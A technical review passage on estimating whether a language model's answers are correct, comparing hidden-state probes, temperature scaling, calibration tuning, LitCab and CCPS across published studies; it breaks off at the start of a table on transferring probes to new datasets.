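The best layers are usually a little past the middle. Xi and colleagues found a plateau at about 60–65% of the model's depth, and chose layer 24 of 40 for Qwen3-14B and layer 20 of 34 for Ministral-3-8B. The forecasting researchers independently chose layer 21 of 36, or 58% of the depth.

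Probes trained on layers near the output did worse in Xi and colleagues' tests, especially on unfamiliar datasets. Kale also found that calibration often deteriorated in the last layers. This is probably because those layers are specialised for predicting the next token and keep less information about the answer as a whole.

Kale reports the best results at layers 16 to 24, but these layer numbers don't apply directly to models of different sizes. Layer 24 is three quarters of the way through Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, but less than 40% of the way through Qwen3-32B, which has 64. Kale also tested only every eighth layer, so its results don't show exactly which layer is best.

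The choice of settings within the plateau hardly matters on familiar questions, but it can matter more on others. For each model, Xi and colleagues identified 40 probe settings whose Brier scores on the TriviaQA validation questions were within 0.005 of the best. For Qwen3-14B, the worst of these had an ECE of 0.079 on EntityQuestions, a set of questions about people, places and other entities, compared with 0.014 for the chosen probe. Validation on TriviaQA alone could not have revealed this difference. Even the worst setting was far better calibrated than the model's verbalized confidence, which had an ECE of 0.529.

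A probe can also use what a layer's feed-forward block adds to the hidden state, instead of the hidden state itself. This made almost no difference. Averaged over four datasets, the AUROC for Qwen3-14B was 0.849 with the block's output and 0.848 with the hidden state.

A reasonable search covers five or six layers between 50% and 70% of the model's depth and uses validation questions from more than one dataset if possible.

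### Combining several hidden states

Pooling combines several hidden states into one input for the probe. "Mean pooling" can refer to averaging over tokens or over layers. Yang and colleagues averaged over layers at the last token of the question, which removes the need to choose a layer. In their preliminary tests, this average did better on validation questions than any single layer or the maximum over layers.

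The term more often means averaging over tokens at a single layer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* compares this with two more flexible methods. In the table, $x_i$ is the hidden state at token $i$ of $n$, and the parameter counts are for a hidden size of 4,096.

| Pooling over tokens | Input to the probe | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i$ | 4,097 |
| Attention | $\sum_i a_i x_i$, where the weights $a_i$ are a softmax over $x_i \cdot q$ | 8,193 |
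| Covariance | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (L^\top x_i)(R^\top x_i)^\top$ | 528,385 |

Mean pooling gives every token the same weight, so a signal at one token of a 1,000-token response nearly disappears. Attention pooling learns a vector $q$ that sets each token's weight. Covariance pooling uses two learned matrices, $L$ and $R$, to reduce each hidden state to two lists of 64 numbers. It multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other and averages the 4,096 products over the tokens. The probe can then use information about which features tend to appear together, which mean pooling loses.

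On the forecasting model, attention probes ranked answers well but were persistently overconfident. Covariance probes ranked them just as well and were better calibrated. The chosen covariance probe had an ECE of 0.044 on 3,020 forecasts, compared with 0.093 for verbalized confidence. Both had an AUROC of about 0.76, so the probe improved calibration but not ranking.

The advantage of covariance pooling did not hold for every model. On GLM-4.5-Air, a plain linear probe had the lowest ECE, at 0.097, and the attention probe had an ECE of 0.102. On GLM-4.7-Flash, covariance pooling gave the best ranking, with an AUROC of 0.790, but the researchers preferred a mean-pooling probe with an AUROC of 0.768 and an ECE of 0.054.

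All these calibration figures are for raw scores. Temperature scaling can often correct the kind of overconfidence that the attention probes had, so it might have reduced or eliminated the gap in ECE between attention and covariance pooling. The comparison therefore shows which probe needs correcting but doesn't establish which is better.

Pooling over tokens also takes more work because it uses the hidden states of the whole response. Attention and covariance probes require all of those states during training, since the probes' weights change at every step. Starting with a single state at a well-chosen position is simpler.

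### Linear probes and larger networks

A linear probe can only use a weighted sum of the entries of $h$. A network with a hidden layer can also use interactions between entries, but this has helped little in practice.

Xi and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 256 units on the same states and grades as their linear probe. For Qwen3-14B, this raised the number of parameters from about 5,000 to 1.3 million. On TriviaQA, the network had an ECE of 0.024 and an AUROC of 0.946, compared with 0.015 and 0.948 for the linear probe. On NQ-open, the network was better, with an ECE of 0.039 against 0.079 and an AUROC of 0.835 against 0.826. Xi and colleagues concluded that neither probe was consistently better. Kale also tried nonlinear probes and found linear ones gave the best results overall.

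The linear probe is the sensible default because it has one penalty to tune and trains to the same result every time. These experiments used at most about 10,000 graded answers, and a larger network might do better with more.

### Two early versions

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained an early predictor of this kind and called its score P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They added an output to a language model at the last token of the question and fine-tuned the whole model along with it, so P(IK) was not strictly a probe. For each training question they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right, the question appeared 20 times with the label "know" and 10 times with the label "don't know". The score partly carried over to new kinds of questions, but was less well calibrated on them.

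In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a classifier on a frozen language model's hidden states to tell true statements from false ones. The classifier's average accuracy on topics left out of its training was between 71% and 83%, depending on the language model. This task differs from predicting whether a model's own answer is right, because the statements did not have to be ones the model would have made.

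The classifier in this work was a feed-forward network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, or about 1.1 million parameters for a hidden size of 4,096. Its success shows that the hidden states contain information about truth, but not that a linear probe could extract it. Later experiments with linear probes provide that evidence. Researchers still often cite this work as evidence for linear probes. Xi and colleagues, for example, list it among uses of a "linearly readable correctness signal".

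### How probes go wrong

Most faults in a probe push its scores in a predictable direction.

| Fault | Effect |
|---|---|
| Too few graded answers, with a weak penalty | Overconfident on new questions, with a lower AUROC |
| Penalty too strong | Scores crowd around the average accuracy |
| Layer or penalty chosen on the test set | Reported results look better than they should |
| New questions easier than the training questions | Underconfident |
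| New questions harder than the training questions | Overconfident |
| Lower sampling temperature than in training | Scores not extreme enough |
| Higher sampling temperature than in training | Scores too extreme, and often too high |

A probe can be poorly calibrated because it was trained on too few labels. Kale trained question-only probes on another probe's scores, and their calibration improved up to about 300 to 400 examples and then levelled off. A score such as 0.8 carries more information than a grade of 1, so a probe trained on grades probably needs more examples. Xi and colleagues used about 10,000 graded answers, and the forecasting researchers used 11,835 graded answers to 3,945 questions for each GLM model.

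Shuffling the grades and retraining the probe is a quick test for bugs and leaks. The new probe should have an AUROC near 0.5 on the test set, and the forecasting researchers confirmed that theirs did. A clearly higher AUROC would mean that information about the test answers is reaching the probe some other way.

**Choosing on the test set.** When Xi and colleagues removed a mild leak from their earlier search, the ECE of the Ministral-3-8B probe on the EntityQuestions test set rose from 0.024 to 0.043. Running the search on the test questions themselves would probably bias the result more.

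**A different base rate.** Training ties a probe's average confidence to the base rate, which is the share of answers in the training data that are right. On a dataset with a different base rate, the probe can still rank answers well while its probabilities are far off. Xi and colleagues trained a probe for Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, where accuracy was 73%, and applied it to MATH-500, where accuracy was 94%. The probe still ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.864, but its ECE was 0.398.

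They attribute the error to the difference in accuracy, but that can't fully explain it. Only 5.6% of the answers were wrong, which limits how much of the ECE can come from overconfidence. The probe's average confidence must therefore have been between about 0.55 and 0.66, lower than on TriviaQA even though the model was right more often. The hidden states must have shifted in a way that lowered the scores.

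How well a probe transfers to a new sampling temperature depends on the model. Xi and colleagues fitted probes to answers sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and applied them to answers sampled at 1.5. For Qwen3-14B, the average ECE was 0.043, slightly better than the 0.047 of a probe fitted at 1.5. For Ministral-3-8B, it was 0.100, compared with 0.054 for a probe fitted at 1.5.

A question-only probe uses a hidden state that does not depend on the sampling temperature, so its prediction stays the same even when a change in temperature changes the model's accuracy. At a low temperature, the model gives its most likely answer more often, so its accuracy on each question moves closer to 0 or 1. In tests by Yang and colleagues with Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.175 raised the probe's Brier score against expected accuracy from 0.116 to 0.135. The model's average accuracy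 rose only from 60.4% to 61.4%, so checking the average would not have revealed the probe's larger error.

### When to rescale the probe's output

Xi and colleagues found on TriviaQA that a linear probe with enough training data and a well-chosen penalty often needs no temperature scaling. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* also leaves the probe's scores unscaled, on the grounds that choosing the version with the lowest validation loss already produces calibrated output. However, the attention probes in that paper were overconfident, so choosing a probe this way does not always ensure calibration.

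Fitting a temperature to the probe's scores on held-out answers shows whether they need rescaling. A temperature clearly above 1 means the probe has overfitted, which is most likely with few labels, attention pooling or a larger network. A temperature clearly below 1 suggests the regularization penalty was too strong. If the temperature is close to 1, the raw scores can stay as they are.

A change in base rate calls for an offset instead. If accuracy in training was $a$ and accuracy on the new questions is $a'$, the corrected log-odds are

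$$w \cdot h + b + \ln\frac{a'}{1-a'} - \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

If accuracy falls from 73% to 50%, the correction subtracts 0.99, and the confidence of 0.71 in the three-number example becomes 0.48. The only new information needed is an estimate of the new accuracy, which 100 graded answers give with a standard error of at most five percentage points.

The formula is exact only if right and wrong answers each produce the same range of hidden states as before. That assumption did not hold for the MATH-500 scores. In such cases, one can fit Platt scaling or retrain the probe using a few hundred graded answers from the new task.

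## Comparing the baselines with calibration tuning

Calibration tuning changes the hidden states that temperature scaling and probes leave fixed. It takes far more compute than the other two, so it has to rank answers better to be worth using. The published comparisons show that it can rank open-ended answers better than temperature scaling, but they do not show that it beats a well-built probe.

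### How calibration tuning works

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration-Tuning*, first described the method at a workshop. Kapoor and colleagues extended it later that year in their larger study on MMLU, which used these steps:

1. Collect questions from 16 public datasets, such as SciQ (science exam questions) and BoolQ (yes/no questions). None of them is part of MMLU.
2. Have the model answer each question with greedy decoding, and grade the answers. This gave about 20,000 graded answers, of which 2,000 were set aside for fitting a temperature.
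3. After each answer, add the question "Is the proposed answer correct?" with the options (i) no and (ii) yes.
4. Train LoRA matrices of rank 8 so that the model puts more probability on the option that matches the grade.
5. Fit a temperature to the model's yes/no judgements of the 2,000 reserved answers.

For a new question, the original model generates the answer with the LoRA matrices switched off. The model then processes the question and answer with the matrices switched on, and its P(True) is the confidence. This requires one extra pass through the model and no further text generation. In the workshop study, Kapoor and colleagues also tried using the tuned model to generate the answers. Its accuracy on MMLU fell from 49.3% to 47.0%, and the ECE of its confidence rose from 0.121 to 0.136.

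The training loss has two parts:

$$L = -\ln p_\theta(C \mid x, \hat{y}, u) + \kappa \,\text{JSD}(p_0, p_\theta)$$

The first part is the NLL of the correct judgement $C$, given the question $x$, the model's answer $\hat{y}$ and the yes/no question $u$. The second is a penalty for drifting from the original model, which compares its next-token probabilities, $p_0$, with those of the tuned model, $p_\theta$, over the tokens of the reference answer. The workshop study set the penalty's weight $\kappa$ to 1.

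JSD stands for Jensen–Shannon divergence. It measures how far two distributions $p$ and $q$ lie from their average, $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$\text{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence can grow without limit when a token is likely under $p$ but has almost no probability under $q$. JSD never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, and stays the same if $p$ and $q$ are swapped.

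Averaged over six models, the penalty reduced ECE from 0.299 to 0.108 but raised AUROC only from 0.702 to 0.716. Kapoor and colleagues label the penalty "KL" in the table with these results, but their appendix describes JSD and reports that KL did not work well enough in either direction, so the label is probably shorthand for JSD.

The penalty on drift probably helps by reducing overfitting, since the original model still writes the answers and drift can't change them. Training ran for 10,000 steps of 32 answers each, so it used every graded answer at least 16 times. Keeping the tuned model close to the original limits how much it can memorise. The penalty mostly corrected the scale of the scores and hardly changed their order, so its effect resembled that of temperature scaling. Kapoor and colleagues don't say whether they measured these two ECE values before or after fitting the temperature.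 If it was before, temperature scaling might have removed much of the same error.

### Results on MMLU with and without options

The main comparison covers LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B, each in a base version and a version tuned to follow instructions. Three of the methods learn from the graded answers, and they form a sequence in which each adds one thing to the last:

- The probe is a small feed-forward network that reads the frozen model's last layer after the question and answer.
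- The LoRA version uses the same network but also trains LoRA matrices inside the model.
- The version called LoRA + Prompt drops the network and has the model answer the yes/no question. This is calibration tuning as described above.

The other three are P(True), verbalized confidence and likelihood-based semantic confidence. The last uses ten samples, and another language model decides which of them match the greedy answer. On multiple-choice questions, the comparison also includes the probability of the chosen letter.

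The probe alone beat the untrained methods when the answer options were shown, but not when they were omitted, where good performance required both LoRA and the yes/no question. Verbalized confidence ranked open-ended answers about as well as the weaker trained methods but remained badly calibrated, even after temperature scaling. Sampling was well calibrated in some cases but ranked answers very poorly.

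Every method in this comparison uses temperature scaling before ECE is measured, which makes the comparison fair. The P(True) results therefore serve as the temperature-scaling baseline. Among the models studied, which included LLaMA-3, prompting the most capable one gave a much lower AUROC on open-ended questions than tuning the weakest, LLaMA-2 7B.

The sampling result is less convincing. Kapoor and colleagues chose the sampling settings arbitrarily, because each trial took a lot of compute, and discarded the least likely 5% of tokens at each step, which makes samples agree more often. Lamb and colleagues got AUROCs of about 0.85 on TriviaQA by sampling at a fitted temperature. The datasets and models differ, but sampling can clearly do better than "very weak".

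### When a temperature matches tuning on multiple choice

The workshop study tested only LLaMA-2 7B in detail, but it compares two temperatures fitted on different data. These are its ECE values on multiple-choice MMLU:

| Method | ECE |
|---|---|
| Raw letter probabilities | 0.227 |
| Letter probabilities, $T$ fitted on other datasets | 0.310 |
| Letter probabilities, $T$ fitted on MMLU's training questions | 0.125 |
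| Probe on the last layer | 0.203 |
| Yes/no question, before calibration tuning | 0.153 |
| Yes/no question, after calibration tuning | 0.121 |

Temperature scaling did almost as well as calibration tuning when the temperature was fitted on matching questions, but fitting it on other datasets made calibration worse than no correction. Jin and colleagues found the same failure with Alpaca. Calibration tuning used no MMLU labels, so its main advantage in ECE was that it carried over to new questions. With a few hundred graded questions of the right kind, temperature scaling could have reached nearly the same ECE using a tiny fraction of the compute.

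Asking the yes/no question without tuning accounted for most of the improvement in ECE over the raw letter probabilities. Tuning then reduced ECE by another 0.032. It had a clearer effect on the accuracy of the yes/no judgements, which rose from 53% to 64%. Always saying "no" would have scored 50.7%, because the model answered 49.3% of the questions correctly. Temperature scaling could not have produced this gain in accuracy, because it never moves a score across 0.5. Kapoor and colleagues did not report AUROC in this study, so its results don't allow a direct comparison with the letter probabilities on ranking.

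### How many graded answers tuning needs

In the larger study, Kapoor and colleagues repeated the tuning with smaller training sets, down to 200 answers. Models tuned on about 1,000 answers beat P(True) and sampling on open-ended MMLU, and performed almost as well as those tuned on 20,000. More data kept helping, but the gains shrank after about 5,000 answers.

This result is often relevant in practice because a small team can grade 1,000 answers. However, the experiment varied the size of the training set, and fitting the temperature requires a separate set of graded answers. If that set stayed at 2,000, the runs with 1,000 training answers used about 3,000 graded answers in total. Kapoor and colleagues also did not plot the probe at each training set size, so we know that tuning on 1,000 answers beats methods with almost no training, but not whether it beats a probe trained on the same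 1,000. A probe has far fewer parameters, so it could plausibly do better on a small training set.

### LitCab, which corrects the token logits

Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023), in *LitCab*, proposed a method between a probe and full tuning. It leaves the language model frozen and adds one linear layer, which reads the last hidden state $h_t$ at each token and adjusts the logits $z_t$:

$$z_t' = z_t + W h_t + b$$

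The confidence is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities after this adjustment. Unlike a temperature, the adjustment depends on the question, so it can change how answers rank.

Training uses the reference answer $y$ and three wrong answers $y'$ sampled from the model. The loss for each question $x$ is

$$\sum_{y'} \max\bigl(0,\; 1 + \hat{p}(y' \mid x) - \hat{p}(y \mid x)\bigr)$$

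where $\hat{p}$ is the confidence. Because $\hat{p}$ is always between 0 and 1, the expression inside the brackets can never be negative. The loss therefore keeps falling until the right answer has a confidence of 1 and the wrong ones have 0. It rewards separation but, unlike NLL or the Brier score, gives no reason to stop at the true probability.

Liu and colleagues tested LitCab on Llama2-7B. The table shows ECE on their five short-answer datasets. The probe is a linear layer on the frozen last-layer state at the end of the question, following the P(IK) idea of Kadavath and colleagues.

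| Dataset | Raw | Temperature | Probe | LitCab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.171 | 0.165 | 0.158 | 0.101 |
| SciQ | 0.094 | 0.091 | 0.188 | 0.084 |
| TriviaQA | 0.112 | 0.079 | 0.215 | 0.081 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.138 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 0.105 |
| WikiQA | 0.075 | 0.066 | 0.239 | 0.075 |

LitCab was clearly better than temperature scaling on Natural Questions and TruthfulQA, and slightly worse on TriviaQA and WikiQA. Reordering answers made little difference overall. Accuracy among the more confident half of the answers changed by between −2.2 and +1.2 percentage points compared with the raw scores. Reordering helped more among the most confident answers on some datasets. On TriviaQA, for example, the share of answers one could keep at 60% accuracy rose from 11% to 20%.

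The probe's results are poor, but Liu and colleagues did not apply temperature scaling to it and gave it only the question as input. They also describe their training sets as small, and an unregularised probe is most overconfident when it is trained on little data.

LitCab's size depends on the vocabulary, because $W$ needs a row for every token. It adds less than 2% more parameters to Llama2-7B. On Llama-3.1-8B, which has a much larger vocabulary, it adds 525 million, or about 6.5%. That is 125 times as many as LoRA adds at rank 8.

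### A re-test on four newer models

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, compared all these methods on models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They built their training data as Kapoor and colleagues did, with about 18,500 graded open-ended answers for training and 2,000 for validation, but used GPT-4o-mini as the grader.

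They also introduced their own method, CCPS, which leaves the language model frozen. For each token of an answer, it nudges the last hidden state in the direction that makes the token less likely, in five steps of increasing size. A small classifier then predicts whether the answer is correct from 75 measurements, such as how large a nudge it takes to change the model's top-ranked token.

The table gives results on open-ended MMLU, with ECE first and AUROC second.

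| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Mistral-Small-24B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.259 / 0.462 | 0.339 / 0.526 | 0.280 / 0.498 | 0.363 / 0.571 |
| P(True) with a temperature | 0.279 / 0.475 | 0.278 / 0.565 | 0.194 / 0.508 | 0.295 / 0.555 |
| Probe, middle layer | 0.230 / 0.499 | 0.149 / 0.499 | 0.151 / 0.502 | 0.136 / 0.499 |
| Probe, upper-middle layer | 0.228 / 0.499 | 0.146 / 0.499 | 0.152 / 0.501 | 0.137 / 0.498 |
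| Probe, last layer | 0.225 / 0.498 | 0.147 / 0.499 | 0.149 / 0.500 | 0.137 / 0.498 |
| LitCab | 0.088 / 0.660 | 0.344 / 0.625 | 0.112 / 0.664 | 0.284 / 0.623 |
| Calibration tuning | 0.088 / 0.709 | 0.094 / 0.693 | 0.108 / 0.682 | 0.229 / 0.563 |
| CCPS | 0.080 / 0.693 | 0.067 / 0.666 | 0.068 / 0.714 | 0.087 / 0.664 |

Each figure is an average over MMLU's 57 subjects, some of which have only 100 questions. Random gaps between confidence and accuracy inflate ECE on sets this small. If a perfectly calibrated method spread its scores evenly over five bins, its ECE on 100 questions would still be about 0.07. The difference between 0.080 and 0.088 on Llama therefore means little.

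For three of the four models, the table supports the original findings on calibration tuning. The tuned models had AUROCs of about 0.7, close to the 0.716 that Kapoor and colleagues reported. They also lowered their confidence on harder questions. Qwen2.5-14B answered 63% of the training questions correctly but only 45.5% of the MMLU questions. Given an ECE of 0.094, its average confidence on MMLU can't have been much above 0.52, so it must have lowered its confidence without seeing any MMLU labels.

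The rows for the probes and the temperature are much less trustworthy.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained probes on three layers of four models and tested them on open-ended MMLU, multiple-choice MMLU and MMLU-Pro. All 36 AUROCs are between 0.493 and 0.506, which is about chance level. Xi and colleagues found probes that ranked answers far better than chance, as did Kale, so a fault in the training or evaluation is a more likely explanation than the hidden states lacking the information.

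Another baseline has the same problem. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also used LoRA to train the models on the yes/no question without the penalty for drift. This baseline should closely resemble the 2024 study's version without a penalty, which had an average AUROC of 0.702, but its AUROC in the re-test was between 0.47 and 0.54 on open-ended questions.

Dividing the yes/no logits by a temperature $T$ can't change AUROC, but the two P(True) rows have different AUROCs for every model. The rescaled scores must therefore come from different logits, perhaps because the prompt or the model's settings changed. The temperature also looks poorly fitted. An extremely high temperature would turn every score into 0.5 and guarantee a Brier score of 0.25, but the fitted temperatures gave worse scores, between 0.293 and 0.344.

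The optimiser may be the cause. Khanmohammadi and colleagues report using the same settings for every method: 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001. Their optimiser moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, so a temperature that started at 1 could not get much past 2. Those settings suit LoRA, but fitting a temperature requires searching until the best value is found.

On multiple choice, the re-test also omits the obvious baseline, the temperature-scaled probability of the chosen letter. It applies temperature scaling only to the yes/no judgement. LitCab, which adjusts the letter probabilities, had an AUROC of 0.77 on Llama and 0.78 on Mistral, compared with 0.63 and 0.57 for calibration tuning. The plain letter probabilities might have beaten calibration tuning too.

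### Why tuning failed on one model

Calibration tuning did badly on Qwen2.5-32B. On open-ended questions, its Brier score was 0.311, worse than answering 0.5 every time, and its AUROC was slightly below that of untuned P(True). On multiple choice, its ECE was 0.452 and its AUROC was 0.516, almost the same as P(True)'s 0.440 and 0.521. The training seems to have had hardly any useful effect.

This is probably a failed run rather than a limit of the method, since the 14-billion-parameter model from the same family gave good results. Khanmohammadi and colleagues report the spread across subjects but not across repeated runs, so the failure rate is unknown. They don't describe applying a temperature to the tuned model. Doing so might have reduced the ECE, but it could not have improved the ranking. A logistic regression is less likely to fail this way because its loss has a single minimum. A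 team that uses calibration tuning should check its AUROC on held-out answers before relying on the scores, and compare it with the AUROC of P(True) on the same answers.

### Does the model's interior have to change?

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that frozen features are usually not enough for open-ended answers, but their probe is too weak a test for such a broad claim. It used only the last layer, although intermediate layers are usually the most informative, as *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) also found. A classifier trained on ordinary sentence embeddings, which contain nothing from inside the answering model, did about as well as this probe. Kapoor and colleagues gave the probe and the tuned models the same graded answers, but they don't report a search over layers or penalties for the probe.

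CCPS is better evidence on this point than the failed probes. It leaves the language model unchanged and trains only about 22,000 parameters for open-ended answers. Its AUROC was lower than calibration tuning's on Llama and Qwen2.5-14B but higher on the other two models. A frozen model can therefore provide roughly as much information about correctness as a tuned one. The comparison favours CCPS somewhat, because Khanmohammadi and colleagues searched for its best architecture but kept the published settings for the other methods.

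Neither study tried a probe placed after the yes/no question. The model computes its "yes" and "no" logits as weighted sums of the last hidden state $h$, so their difference is

$$\ell = (u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}}) \cdot h$$

where $u_{\text{yes}}$ and $u_{\text{no}}$ are the model's fixed weights for the two tokens. P(True) is thus already a linear probe, but with weights that nobody fitted to the grades. Temperature scaling changes only the length of the weight vector, and Platt scaling adds an offset. A logistic regression on the same hidden state can choose any weights, so it includes both as special cases. If it came close to calibration tuning, most of the benefit would come from asking the question and learning how to read the response, and LoRA would add little.

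### What a like-for-like test would need

A fair comparison of temperature scaling, probes and calibration tuning would have these features:

- **The same graded answers.** Every method should learn from the same training set and fit its temperature on the same reserved set. Repeating the test with 200, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 answers would show where tuning starts to beat a probe, if it does.
- **A competent probe.** It should use a linear classifier with a tuned penalty, and choose among several middle layers and at least two positions, one at the end of the answer and one after the yes/no question.
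- **The best raw score for the format.** On multiple choice, that means including the probability of the chosen letter.
- **The same correction for every method.** ECE should appear before and after temperature scaling, and again with an offset. In the re-test, accuracy on open-ended MMLU was 12 to 19 points lower than on the training questions, and a temperature can't correct a change like that.
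- **Equal effort on settings.** Each method needs its own search on validation questions. Giving a temperature and a LoRA model the same learning rate does not treat them equally.
- **Several training runs.** Three or more runs per model would show how often tuning fails.
- **Metrics on pooled answers as well as by subject.** Pooling avoids the inflated ECE of small subjects, while AUROC by subject shows whether a method does more than recognise hard topics.

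## What probes learn and how far they carry over

A probe with a high AUROC may be detecting wrong answers, or it may only be detecting hard questions, which the model answers wrongly more often. The difference matters when the probe is used to choose between answers to the same question or is applied to new data. A probe that has learned only which topics a model gets wrong in one dataset may be of little use on another.

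### Hard topics or wrong answers

Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a person who speaks only English but keeps a record of how often a friend makes mistakes in each foreign language. This person can recognise which language the friend is speaking and estimate the chance of a mistake without understanding what is said. A correctness predictor could take the same shortcut by recognising a question's topic. Three of their experiments provide evidence on how much of a predictor's performance this shortcut explains.

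The first experiment calibration-tuned models on the usual questions and grades but replaced each of the model's answers with an incorrect option. The grades were still for the original answers, so only the question could help predict them. The tuned models did about as well as an ordinary probe, though clearly worse than models tuned on the real answers. Question content alone is therefore enough to match this probe, but the probe may still have used the answers, because two predictors can reach the same AUROC using different information. The drop in performance from replacing the answers shows that models learn something about how answers relate to questions during normal calibration tuning.

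In the second experiment, Kapoor and colleagues trained classifiers on sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a text's meaning. The embeddings came from two general-purpose systems, sBERT and an OpenAI model, neither of which had written the answers. On open-ended MMLU, these classifiers performed about as well as the probe for both LLaMA-2 7B and Mistral 7B. A probe can therefore perform this well without self-knowledge, meaning information available only inside the model that answered. A better probe might still use such information, since this one had access only to the last layer.

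Kapoor and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B to predict whether LLaMA-2 7B's answers were right. It had a higher AUROC than LLaMA-2 7B trained to judge its own answers. This counts against the idea, which they attribute to Kadavath and colleagues, that a model is the best judge of its own work. However, Mistral 7B is also the stronger model, so it may have known the right answer more often. LLaMA-2 could still have information about its own errors that Mistral lacks, but that helps less than Mistral's extra knowledge. A direct test would be to add LLaMA-2's hidden states to Mistral's score and check whether the AUROC rises.

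The third result is useful in practice, whatever its explanation, because an open-weight model can learn to score the answers of a commercial model whose hidden states are unavailable.

### How much the hidden states add

Probes work well even when applied before the first token of the answer, when there is no wrong answer to detect yet. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a linear probe on the last token of the prompt predicted whether a model's first attempt at a program would pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained question-only probes on general trivia and found that they also predicted success on other knowledge datasets, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. "I don't know" replies correlated strongly with the probe's score.

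Prompt length is a weak baseline. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses a much stronger one, which includes the category of each question. Accuracy in the three categories was 62.2%, 33.3% and 19.5%, so category is a good guide to difficulty. A probe on the hidden states predicted correctness only 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the strongest baseline. Within two of the categories, the differences were +3.0 and −2.5 points, and all three differences are within the noise.

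The paper gives a reason to expect this. The model itself determines whether it refuses to answer, so its hidden states must contain whatever produces a refusal. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, and the model may not represent the relevant facts. This could make a correctness signal weak, but larger models encode more facts about the world and may have a stronger signal.

The model's own output confidence is another demanding baseline. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, controlled for it in 14 models, which removed 60.3% of the probe's signal on average. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to a predictor that already used output-side information raised AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. The gains were only 0.002 and 0.004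 on a task about whether identifiers exist in a fixed knowledge base, where the baseline was already close to perfect. All four gains were statistically distinguishable from zero.

Xi and colleagues found a larger benefit on factual questions. They trained a logistic regression on four visible features: the length of the reasoning, the number of hesitations, the stated confidence and the token probabilities. For Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, this regression had an AUROC of 0.858, while their probe had 0.948. Hidden states therefore contain information that these outputs lack, but a probe's raw AUROC overstates how much. For anyone who already has output scores, the relevant measure is the gain from adding the probe to them.

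### Choosing between answers to the same question

Within-question AUROC removes the effect of differences in difficulty between questions, because it compares only answers to the same question. Xi and colleagues calculated it for their TriviaQA probe on four datasets. They also sampled 32 answers per question and picked the one with the highest probe score. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B. The last column is the share of questions with at least one right answer among the 32, which is the highest accuracy any selection method could reach.

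| Dataset | AUROC, all answers | AUROC, within question | Accuracy, highest probe score | Accuracy, majority vote | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.948 | 0.743 | 77.8% | 77.1% | 87.9% |
| EntityQuestions | 0.913 | 0.700 | 31.5% | 30.6% | 44.7% |
| NQ-open | 0.826 | 0.587 | 45.8% | 49.2% | 69.5% |
| SimpleQA | 0.705 | 0.561 | 7.4% | 7.7% | 24.6% |

Most of the probe's ability to rank answers came from separating easy questions from hard ones. Over all 1,019 questions with both right and wrong answers, its within-question AUROC was 0.650, compared with 0.637 for counting how many samples gave the same answer. For Ministral-3-8B, counting did better than the probe, at 0.669 against 0.637. Using a different layer would not have helped much, because on TriviaQA the accuracy of the selected answers stayed between 74.8% and 77.8% across all 40 layers of Qwen3-14B.

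An AUROC of 0.650 is still well above chance, so the probe detects more than question difficulty. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) also found that probes could separate correct from incorrect answers to the same question, and that the signal was strongest at the tokens containing the answer itself. Xi and colleagues instead used the token just before the answer, and found that it worked about as well as any other position they tried, including those in the answer.

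Similar evidence comes from probing a model before it states an answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) applied probes to the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning. Among 412 responses that had not stated an answer by then, the hidden states predicted eventual correctness with an AUROC of 0.758. This figure is imprecise because only 45 of these responses turned out to be wrong. Across questions, a predictor using the visible text did about as well, but the hidden states still helped to distinguish two answers to the same question.

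The weakness matters most when a model is consistently wrong. Xi and colleagues trained a separate probe on MMLU and tested it on 1,502 questions, asking each one with its options in four orders that put the correct option in each position once. They grouped the questions by whether Qwen3-14B's usual answer stayed the same.

| Usual answer across the four orders | Accuracy | Average probe score | Average stated confidence |
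|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer, right | 98.7% | 0.909 | 0.938 |
| Answer changes with the order | 42.0% | 0.573 | 0.848 |
| Same answer, wrong | 4.4% | 0.674 | 0.889 |

The probe scored consistent mistakes higher on average than answers that changed with the order, although the changing answers were right almost ten times as often. It seems to respond partly to how stable the model's answer is, which temperature scaling can't correct. A high probe score therefore does little to rule out a misconception that the model has firmly learned.

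### Moving a probe to other questions

A probe that mainly estimates question difficulty can still be useful if its estimates hold for new questions. Xi and colleagues trained their probe only on TriviaQA and did not refit it for the other datasets. The table compares the probe's ECE with that of Qwen3-14B's verbalized confidence.

| Test set | Model's accuracy | ECE, verbalized confidence | ECE, probe |
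|---|---|---|---|
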